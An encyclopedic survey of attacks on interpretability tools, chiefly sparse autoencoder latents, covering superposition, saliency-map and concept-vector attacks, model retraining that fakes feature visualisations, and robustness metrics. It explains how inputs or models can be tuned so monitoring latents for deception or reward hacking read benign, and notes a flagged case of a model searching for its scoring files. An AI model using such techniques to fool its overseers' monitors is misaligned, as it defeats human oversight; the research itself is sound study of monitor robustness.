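# Adversarial manipulation of sparse autoencoder features and dictionary-based interpretations

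## What are dictionary latents, and why might superposition make them easy to fool?

Adversarial manipulation of sparse autoencoders is the deliberate alteration of a neural network's input so that a tool for interpreting the network gives a misleading picture of its internal computations. The tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small neural network that takes the thousands of numbers a larger network computes at some stage and rewrites them as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Researchers label these patterns in plain language, such as "French text" or "security vulnerability". Since 2025, several groups have tested whether the labels stay reliable when someone chooses inputs to make them misleading. The subject combines the older fields of interpretability, the attempt to explain the computations inside neural networks, and adversarial machine learning, the search for inputs on which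 networks fail.

### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and layer is an activation vector, written h. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, h has 4,096 entries.

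A single entry of h seldom has a clear meaning, because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually assume that the network represents a property of the input as a direction in the space of activations, so that h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. A property represented this way is called a feature. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives "is in French" as an example. The features are not known in advance, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover their directions from a large sample of activations.

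It does so in two steps, which Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write as follows:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset (the bias) and applies a function φ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, z, has many more entries than h. Each entry is a latent, which fires when its value is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each latent's value sets how much of its direction goes into ĥ. The reconstruction error is the difference h − ĥ.

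Training the autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity, which means having few latents active at once. Sparsity matters because a person can make sense of a dozen active latents but not ten thousand. The average number of active latents is called L0. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined autoencoders with as many as 131,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

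The function φ determines when a latent fires. ReLU, the oldest option, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. TopK keeps the K largest values and discards the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to autoencoders for language models to fix a problem with ReLU. When a feature is absent, the encoder's raw value for it is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets false positives through. A threshold screens them out, but it also makes the output jump from zero to θ when the raw value rises slightly past θ. With TopK, the cutoff depends on the other latents, so a latent can drop to zero without any change in its own raw value because others have risen above it.

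### Labels, and what people want from them

Training produces directions without labels. To label them, Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of ordinary text through a model, recorded where each latent fired, and had a language model briefly guess what 40 short excerpts per latent had in common, with the firing tokens marked. One latent fired on phrases like "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return. To test each label, a language model had to use it to distinguish excerpts on which the latent fires from excerpts on which it doesn't. Many labels never get such a check. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes an automated agent for testing labels, notes that explanations written in a single pass often lack validation and miss latents that respond to several distinct patterns. Even a label that passes has only been shown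 to predict firing on ordinary text, which is weak evidence about inputs designed to break the match between label and latent.

Much of the literature, including Paulo and colleagues, uses "feature" for both the autoencoder's unit and the property that the network represents. Using separate terms helps here, because the whole difficulty is that the two may not match. A latent labelled "deception" may fire when the network isn't representing deception, or stay at zero when it is.

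That gap matters because developers already use latents to watch for concepts. For the April 2026 system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose latents for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and awareness of being evaluated. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which a latent's peak value reached the top one per cent of a reference set. A model-based pipeline then grouped and filtered them, and people read the most worrying groups. In one flagged episode, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. Similar tools exist for open-weight models, such as *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of autoencoders for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families that is offered for everyday model development as well as research.

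Anthropic ran its pipeline on transcripts from training, where no outsider was choosing inputs to fool the latents. Li and colleagues consider an adversarial setting, in which a user could word a prompt so that a harmful request produces benign-looking latents and gets past a safety system built on them.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by search, that causes an error of the searcher's choosing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small changes to images that most increased a classifier's error. The resulting pictures looked almost the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights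 of average size m, then shifting every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Defences have improved slowly, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Position* that robustness even to these tightly bounded changes remains largely unsolved. A token cannot shift by a tiny amount, so attacks on language models swap or add whole tokens, and in the strictest tests only one.

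### Superposition and interference

The idea that connects these perturbations with latents is superposition, which comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if they overlap somewhat. Overlap causes less interference when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features then seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time,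 it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

Large models would also benefit from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has to choose among more than 128,000 possible next tokens using a vector with 4,096 entries.

The cost of overlap shows up on readout. Suppose that h is a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length one, in amounts a_i. To find out how much of feature j is present, project h onto v_j:

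v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summing over every i other than j.

The term a_j is the true amount. The sum is interference, the false reading that other features cause because their directions overlap with v_j. It would vanish if all directions were at right angles. On natural inputs most of the a_i are zero, so little interference accumulates, and a negative bias or a threshold can remove it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, stress that this protection is statistical. It relies on the sum staying within its usual range, and an attacker can raise many overlapping features together, each by a negligible amount, until the total interference passes the threshold.

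An example with three features in two dimensions illustrates the mechanism. Let the feature directions be v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (0.6, 0.8) and v3 = (−0.8, 0.6), and let a latent fire when its reading exceeds 0.65. The overlap is 0.6 between v1 and v2, −0.8 between v1 and v3, and zero between v2 and v3.

| Activation h | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
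| v2 + 0.1 v1 | 0.70 | 1.06 | −0.08 | 1 and 2 |
| 1.1 v2 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| v1 + 0.5 v3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 | none |

In the top row, only feature 2 is present. Latent 1 reads 0.6, all of it interference, and the threshold keeps it from firing. Adding 0.1 units of feature 1 raises the reading to 0.70, so latent 1 fires at seven times the true amount of feature 1. Strengthening feature 2 by 10 per cent instead also makes latent 1 fire, even though feature 1 is absent. In the bottom row, feature 1 is present at full strength, but half a unit of feature 3 cancels enough of latent 1's reading that no latent fires.

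The encoder causes some of the error in this example. It outputs 0.70 and 1.06, from which the decoder rebuilds roughly (1.34, 0.85) instead of the true activation, (0.7, 0.8). The values 0.1 and 1 would have rebuilt it exactly, and a slower search for the best code could have found them. The amortisation gap is how much worse a one-pass encoder does than such a search. Real encoders learn their own weights and biases, and real dictionaries have far smaller overlaps spread over far more directions, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs.

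### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack on small networks that compress a list of sparse features and then reconstruct it. They allowed perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Following the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) worked badly for very sparse features, because most output units were at zero and provided no gradient. They instead derived the best attack on each feature algebraically and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

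The three-direction example suggests why superposition might help an attacker. Reading 1 weights the three feature amounts by 1, 0.6 and −0.8, whereas without superposition the weights would be 1, 0 and 0. Suppose an attacker can move the feature amounts by a total distance of 0.1. Without superposition, this raises the reading by at most 0.1. In the example, the attacker can raise it by about 0.14 by spreading the change over all three features. When directions of length one are evenly spread, the squared length of this list of weights equals the number of features per dimension, so the same total change can raise the reading further when more features share each dimension.

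Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and, using the same kind of attack as Elhage and colleagues, found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. Gradient attacks showed the same trend, except for a marked dip where features settle into opposite pairs, which they did not explain. The dip suggests that vulnerability depends on how the features overlap as well as how crowded they are. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that networks trained on attacked inputs ended up with fewer features per dimension.

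It is harder to say how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues declined to guess what share of real adversarial examples superposition explains, because there are good explanations that don't involve it. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in a real model, which is the experiment that would settle the question. Stevinson and colleagues make the most defensible version of the claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their synthetic networks, a standard gradient attack found perturbations that pointed in almost exactly the direction predicted from the geometry of the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 is a perfect match).

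All three of these studies attacked a network's own output. An autoencoder processes the same activation through a separate encoder that the network never uses, so the latents can change without a change in the network's behaviour, and vice versa. If the network's next layer filters out interference that the encoder lets through, a latent can switch on without affecting anything the network does. If a change to h lies in the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild, or stays below every latent's threshold, it may affect the network but not the latents. Researchers study both kinds of failure.

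## What happened when earlier interpretation methods were attacked?

Researchers had seen interpretations fail to match a network's behaviour before anyone attacked a sparse autoencoder. Between 2017 and 2024 they attacked three older methods, mostly on image classifiers. Saliency maps mark the pixels that matter to a decision, concept vectors measure how much a human concept matters to a class, and feature visualisations show the images that most strongly activate one unit. Some attackers could change the image, others the examples that define a concept, and others the network itself.

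### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to the network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient of g(x), the network's score for the class it chose. The map lists the derivatives ∂g/∂x_j, one per pixel, and each derivative measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A popular variant, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a series of images between a neutral reference and the real image.

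Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that altered its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. No pixel value could change by more than a small ε. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated importance in a region chosen in advance. In one example, the network still correctly recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

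On 512 photographs, these attacks distorted the maps far more than random noise did. Noise alone, at ε = 8, left an overlap of less than 30 per cent between the thousand most important pixels before and after, although it did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. Overlap among top-ranked items is a harsh measure because many items with nearly equal scores can trade places. The same caution applies to counts of top-ranked latents.

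Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training examples that affected it most. On pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map that they wanted. They adjusted the image x to minimise

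‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, g is now the network's full output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds the output in place. One target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

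### The curvature argument

Dombrowski and colleagues explained the result with geometry. The images that give the network the same score as the original form a surface in the space of images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the score constant has to move along the surface, so the gradient changes direction only as much as the perpendicular turns. The surface's curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular turns.

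A network with ReLU units has flat pieces of surface that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To get a finite bound, they replaced ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The network's second derivatives cannot exceed β times a constant that depends on the weights.
2. The second derivatives along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, give the surface's curvature.
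3. If the gradient never becomes shorter than some fixed length, the largest curvature, λ_max, is therefore at most βC for some constant C.
4. Adding up the turning along the shortest path on the surface between two images, p and p₀, gives the bound.

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length one, and d is the path length. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along a curved surface, which leaves the attacker more room for manipulation. The bound shows that low curvature limits manipulation, but not that high curvature always allows it.

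For example, suppose a network with two inputs computes g = x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation assigns all the importance to x. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation assigns all the importance to y. Changing each input by 0.01 reverses the explanation without affecting the output.

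As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map on a copy of the network with softplus units and a β of about 1, while the original network still makes the decisions. In the example, the smoothed gradient is about (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first point, and the two values swap at the second, so the map barely moves. On real images, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target it directly, but the smoothed maps still resisted manipulation better than ordinary ones. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but required more computation.

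A drawback of smoothing is that the map describes the network's average behaviour near a point instead of its behaviour at that exact point. At the first point in the example, a tiny change in y has no effect on the real network, yet the smoothed map gives y nearly half the importance.

### Is the explanation wrong, or is the network unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves give the most important reply to these attacks. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one input. The maps before and after the attack are both correct for their own inputs, as are both gradients in the two-input example. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity changes sharply between two nearly identical images.

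In Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis, an attacker cannot change the gradient of a linear model by changing the input, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the gradient, as they do for the output in an ordinary adversarial example. They also found that the direction that most changes the saliency map can be at right angles to the direction that most changes the prediction.

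The reply is a stronger defense of the map as a measurement than of its use in practice. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a scan wants to know why the network called the tissue malignant. If the map highlights a different patch on an indistinguishable scan with the same diagnosis, it is a poor guide to where to take a biopsy, even if it shows the gradient accurately.

### Concept vectors

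TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, dates from 2018 and measures the importance of concepts instead of pixels. To find out how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and records the network's activations for both at some layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the dividing plane and points to the stripes side. For each image x that the network classifies as a zebra, the analyst computes

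S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network, from that activation to the zebra score. A positive S means that moving the activation towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score, in the version attacked here, is the average of S over all those images.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the pictures of stripes but not the network or the zebra pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range to move each picture's activation towards the average activation of unrelated images. The concept vector that the classifier learned from these pictures no longer represented stripes. At one layer, the score for stripes on zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.39. Changes designed for other layers lowered it to between 0.29 and 0.40.

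The researchers could also aim for a particular false result. After they altered pictures of corgis to move their activations towards the average for honeycomb textures, corgis appeared to be important to the network's recognition of honeycombs. The stripe pictures altered using one network also lowered the scores in two networks of different design, at all but one of the layers tested. The zebra test used only 40 pictures to define the concept. Analysts often reuse such sets, so tampering with one set could distort many later analyses.

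Brown and Kvinge concluded that these methods are brittle even without an attacker, partly because random noise on the stripe pictures also lowered the score. The TCAV evidence for this varies by layer. Noise cut the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer, but by no more than 0.08 at the other three they reported.

### Changing the model instead of the input

An attacker who manipulates images must change each one separately, but someone who controls the network can retrain it so that its explanations mislead on every input. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) treats model manipulation as a separate threat from adversarial examples, alongside poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model).

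Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three already trained image classifiers with a penalty on their saliency maps. One penalty made the maps highlight the border of the image regardless of its content. Another exchanged the elephant's map with the fire engine's in pictures that contained both. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The false maps appeared across the whole set of held-out images, and a network trained to fool one explanation method often fooled others. Heo and colleagues had in mind a developer whose income predictor relies on race and sex, and who hides this from a regulator instead of fixing it.

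*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains theoretically why such retraining can reduce accuracy so little. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A function with fixed values on that surface can have any derivatives perpendicular to it. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic image and still have very different gradients. The manipulated map is again an accurate gradient, but much of it concerns images the network will never receive.

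### Feature visualisations

A feature visualisation describes a unit by the inputs that activate it most. These can be real images from a dataset, or a synthetic image made by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, attacked interpretations based on the real images that activate a unit most strongly. They retrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to change these top images for all the units in a layer at once. One attack reduced each unit's activations on its original top ten images. Another pushed goldfish images to the top, so that many different units appeared to detect goldfish. The model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They also checked whether each unit's old behaviour had moved to a neighbouring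 unit, and found little sign that it had.

The attacks did change the units to some extent, though. The correlation between a unit's ranking of images before and after the attack averaged 0.53 in the first attack and 0.65 in the goldfish attack, where 1 would mean no change. The new explanations were therefore partly accurate, because the units now behaved differently. The synthetic images hardly changed. For example, one unit whose top images were mostly goldfish still had a synthetic image that suggested cats.

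Interpretations based on synthetic images are no safer from attack. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit into a network, with one unit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passes on the signal of a unit that detects feathers, and for synthetic images, that of a unit that detects doughnuts. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows doughnuts. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

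In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrained the network's existing weights, which avoided adding extra parts that an inspector could spot. Their method relies on the search for a synthetic image starting from a predictable kind of noise. Along the route from that noise to a chosen target image q_t, they trained the unit's gradient at each point q to equal γ(q_t − q), where γ is a positive constant. This gradient points at the target, so each step of the search moves closer to it. They also trained the network to keep its activations on real images close to their original values. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the visualisation of the "wolf spider" unit took on the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian. The unit identified wolf spiders as well as before, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent.

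Bareeva and colleagues also describe how an audit that uses a sparse autoencoder could be misled. They trained a weapon detector on data that labelled assault rifles as harmless, then made the visualisation of its rifle feature resemble a penguin. An auditor who found features with an autoencoder and named them only from visualisations would miss the problem. The researchers did not use an autoencoder themselves; they located the rifle feature by comparing average activations.

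As a defence, they suggest looking at the real images that activate a feature most. For the rifle feature, the top hundred contained no penguins. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that casts doubt on this defence, because it altered the real and synthetic images together without reducing the accuracy of a ResNet-50. The attack had less effect on the circuit behind a unit, which consists of the earlier units that contribute most to it. At least half of the units in each layer of the circuit remained in it. That is a loose standard for calling a circuit unchanged, but it suggests that tracing how a unit gets its value may be harder to fool than looking at what activates it.

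Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker will rarely have the chance to rebuild a network, and they also asked whether visualisations mislead in ordinary networks. They compared the activations for a class's synthetic image with those for real images of the class. Through the first two thirds of an unmodified network, the activations for the synthetic image differed from those for real images of its class about as much as the activations for images of other classes did.

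Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values does not guarantee that anyone can predict even whether a new input's value will be nearer the top or the bottom. For any neural network, there is another with the same extremes and very different values in between. This worst-case result does not show how often visualisations mislead in networks that people actually train. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

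### Co-operative and adversarial settings

Whether these attacks matter in practice depends on who provides the explanation and why. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a setting co-operative if the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, and adversarial if their interests conflict. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may have to explain the decision to a customer who could use the explanation to challenge it, so the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest.

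Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single correct account of how much each input contributed to a complicated model's output. The bank may therefore not need an attack, because the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, when training the model, the exact shape of its decision boundary. For the same person and the same model, one method gave a large role to the first of 12 inputs, while another gave the largest role to the ninth. Someone who trains a dictionary can similarly choose its size, its sparsity and the layer it reads.

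Li and colleagues apply these terms to sparse autoencoders, but their attacker is a user of the model rather than the provider of the explanation, and can change the input but not the network or the dictionary. Attacks on the model become relevant when an outside auditor inspects a network that its developer had the chance to alter beforehand.

### What carries over to dictionaries

The work on feature visualisations applies most directly to labels, which are also based on examples that activate a latent. The proof by Geirhos and colleagues suggests that strong examples are little guide to the rest of a latent's range. Top examples can be misleading about single neurons even without tampering, and the goldfish attack shows that a developer could also arrange the examples deliberately.

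The attack on concept vectors is the closest precedent for attacks on latents, because it moves activations directly. If small changes to pixels can move an activation from one concept's region to another's, they can also affect an encoder that takes the same layer as input. However, Brown and Kvinge did not require the network's output to stay the same for the altered pictures. Their results show that activations are easy to move, but not whether they can move this far without changing the output.

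The curvature argument does not apply to sparse autoencoder latents. A saliency map is a gradient, so it can reverse while the network's output stays the same. A latent is computed forward from the activation h. Its raw value, before φ, is w · h + b, where w is its row of encoder weights and b is its bias. If a changed input moves the activation by Δh, the raw value changes by w · Δh, which can never exceed the length of w times the length of Δh. This bound does not depend on the curvature of the network's output surface, and it means the raw value can change a lot only if the activation moves far or the encoder weights are large. The cutoffs in JumpReLU and TopK can still switch a latent on or off abruptly, even when its raw value changes little.

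The reply that the explanation is accurate and the network is unstable is also weaker for latents than for saliency maps. A correctly computed saliency map is accurate by definition. A latent's value is accurate in the same limited sense, but people rely on its label. If a one-word change to a prompt makes a "deception" latent fire, the reply holds only if the network's own representation of deception has also changed. Otherwise, the dictionary or the label is wrong.

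## How is the robustness of a latent defined and measured?

To show that an attack on a latent succeeded, a researcher has to measure how much the meaning of a text changed and how much its latents changed. Li and colleagues define robustness using these two quantities.

### Two ways to fail

The definition assumes that an ideal map, f_c, turns any text x into a list of how strongly each concept is present in it. Nobody has this map. It stands in for the right answer, against which Li and colleagues compare the text's latent values z, or its code. Let d_c be the distance between the meanings of two texts and d_z the distance between their codes. A dictionary fails if either of these happens:

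- Two texts have nearly the same meaning but very different codes (d_c < ε_c and d_z > δ_z).
- Two texts have very different meanings but nearly the same code (d_c > δ_c and d_z < ε_z).

The researcher chooses the cutoffs ε and δ. Two inputs' codes differ too much if a harmless rewording turns off a "deception" latent, and too little if a request for help with insider trading produces the same code as a question about watches. The encoder takes the network's activation as input, so either failure could come from the network or from the autoencoder.

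Without f_c, nobody can search over meanings, so Li and colleagues search over texts. Their distance between texts, d_x, is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. An untargeted attack starts from a text x₁ and looks for a nearby text x₁′ with a code as different as possible:

maximise d_z(z₁, z₁′) subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x

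A targeted attack also takes an unrelated text x₂ and tries to imitate its code:

minimise d_z(z₁′, z₂) subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x

In the experiments, ε_x is one token. If x₁ and x₂ are 15 edits apart, then x₁′ and x₂ are still at least 14 edits apart, so a successful targeted attack produces two very different texts with similar codes.

### Counting shared latents

For attacks on the whole set of active latents, which Li and colleagues call population-level, d_z is one minus the concept overlap ratio:

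overlap = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Here I_k(z) is the set of k latents with the highest values, and k is the number of latents active on the target text. For attacks on a single latent, called individual-level attacks, d_z is 1 if the latent is active in only one of the two codes, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two codes share 40 of their top k = 50 latents. The overlap ratio is 40/50, or 0.80. Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either set. Each set has 10 latents that the other lacks, so the index is 40/60, or 0.67. For sets of equal size, an overlap of r equals a Jaccard index of r/(2 − r), so an overlap of 0.20 is an index of 0.11.

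The measures can also give different values for the same change. If all 50 original latents stay on and 25 new ones switch on, the Jaccard index is 50/75, again 0.67, although no latent was lost. The overlap ratio is 1 if the new latents are all weaker than the original 50, and 0.5 if they are all stronger. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) avoids this ambiguity with a third measure, the share of the original latents that switch off, which is zero here.

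Both levels of measurement are largely insensitive to how much activations change. The overlap ratio drops as much when a latent slips from rank 50 to rank 51 as when the strongest latent disappears. The individual measure does not change when a latent's activation falls from 10 to 0.1, as long as the latent stays active.

The overlap ratio also needs a baseline. Two random sets of 50 latents from a dictionary of 131,000 would almost never share a latent, but real texts share many. Li and colleagues selected pairs of unrelated texts with a starting overlap below 0.30, or 0.35 for their smallest model, and several of their published examples start just under 0.30. One likely reason for the shared latents is that they add the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text and read the latents at the end, where the wording is always the same. In this setup, an overlap of 0.25 between a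 text and its altered version is about as low as the overlap between unrelated texts.

The reported figures average the results of separate attacks on every position in the text and one attack that adds a token at the end. A real attacker would keep only the most effective attack, so the averages understate what a one-token change can do.

### Does edit distance track meaning?

Replacing meaning with edit distance requires an assumption, which Li and colleagues state as follows:

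L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

A map with this property is bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand side means that a few edits cannot change the meaning much, and the left-hand side means that many edits must change it. Li and colleagues justify this by observing that small changes to a text usually shift its meaning slightly and gradually.

If each word counts as a token, "The drug is not safe for children" is one edit away from "The drug is safe for children" and means the opposite. "Kids can take this medicine without harm" is seven edits away from the original sentence and means almost the same. If the negation changes the meaning by 1 unit and the paraphrase changes it by 0.1, then L₂ must be at least 1 and L₁ at most 0.1/7, or about 0.014, so one edit could change the meaning by anything from 0.014 to 1. For texts of limited length, some pair of constants always fits as long as no two texts mean exactly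 the same thing. The assumption is therefore useful only if L₁ and L₂ are close together, and in this example they differ by a factor of at least 70.

Such cases are easy to find. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared statements of decisions with minimally edited reversals and with faithful restatements. The reversals had an average word overlap (Jaccard) of about 0.72 with the original, and the restatements about 0.06. Surface similarity tracks meaning better across ordinary pairs of sentences, but still loosely. *Tübingen-CL at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), an entry in a competition to predict how closely related people judge two sentences to be, reports a rank correlation of 0.51 between those judgements and a similarity score based on character edits. This correlation overstates how well edit distance measures sameness of meaning, because statements with opposite meanings,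 such as "safe" and "not safe", can still be closely related.

Measuring meaning with a language model's sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) doesn't obviously solve the problem. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons that didn't control for word overlap. In comparisons that did, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36.

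People who design tests for language models have long used small edits. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes how researchers can make small changes to test examples to find out where a model's answers change. It compares this method to a minimal pair in linguistics, which is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings.

An automated search makes this problem worse because it does not favor edits that preserve meaning. One attack by Li and colleagues changes the headline "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", an edit that should switch off a latent for retail. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave word-level attacks an average score of only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 for how well they preserved the original meaning.

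A large change in the latents after one edit is therefore a failure under the definition only if the edit preserves the text's meaning, which someone has to check separately. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes treating edit distance and meaning as separate constraints, and asking people whether the change preserves the meaning instead of whether the texts are "similar". It suggests accepting an attack only if the average answer is at least 4 out of 5 ("agree").

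### Paraphrases and margins

Another approach is to start from texts that mean the same and count how often a latent survives. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of latent i as

S_i = the average, over texts x on which i fires, of the probability that i also fires on a random paraphrase of x.

The idea comes from Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), who used similar texts instead of strict paraphrases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the new texts that did not make it fire as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83 per cent for other real excerpts, so most of the failures were due to the latent and not the generated texts.

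Only 82 of the 1,347 latents with good scores for their automatic explanations fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. The others fired too rarely or failed to fire on shortened versions of their own excerpts, so the result may favour simpler latents.

Sensitivity measures how a latent behaves on average, whereas robustness depends on the worst case an attacker can find. If a latent stays active on 99 per cent of the paraphrases of some text, someone who tries 300 independent paraphrases has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that deactivates it. A latent can therefore have high sensitivity and poor robustness. Low sensitivity is stronger evidence about robustness, because it shows that the latent fails even without an attacker.

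A latent's margin, the gap between its raw value and the cutoff for firing, helps predict whether it will fail. With a fixed threshold, a latent with margin m and encoder weights w switches off only if the activation moves by at least m/‖w‖. If m is 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 2, a movement of 0.25 in the right direction is enough. With TopK, the cutoff can move too. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, a small language model, Huang and colleagues found that paraphrasing switched off 94.1 per cent of the active latents nearest the cutoff and 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. Rare latents became less reliable as K, the number of latents allowed to be active, increased. When K rose from 32 to 128, average sensitivity among latents that fire on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations fell from 0.645 to 0.497, although the reconstruction improved.

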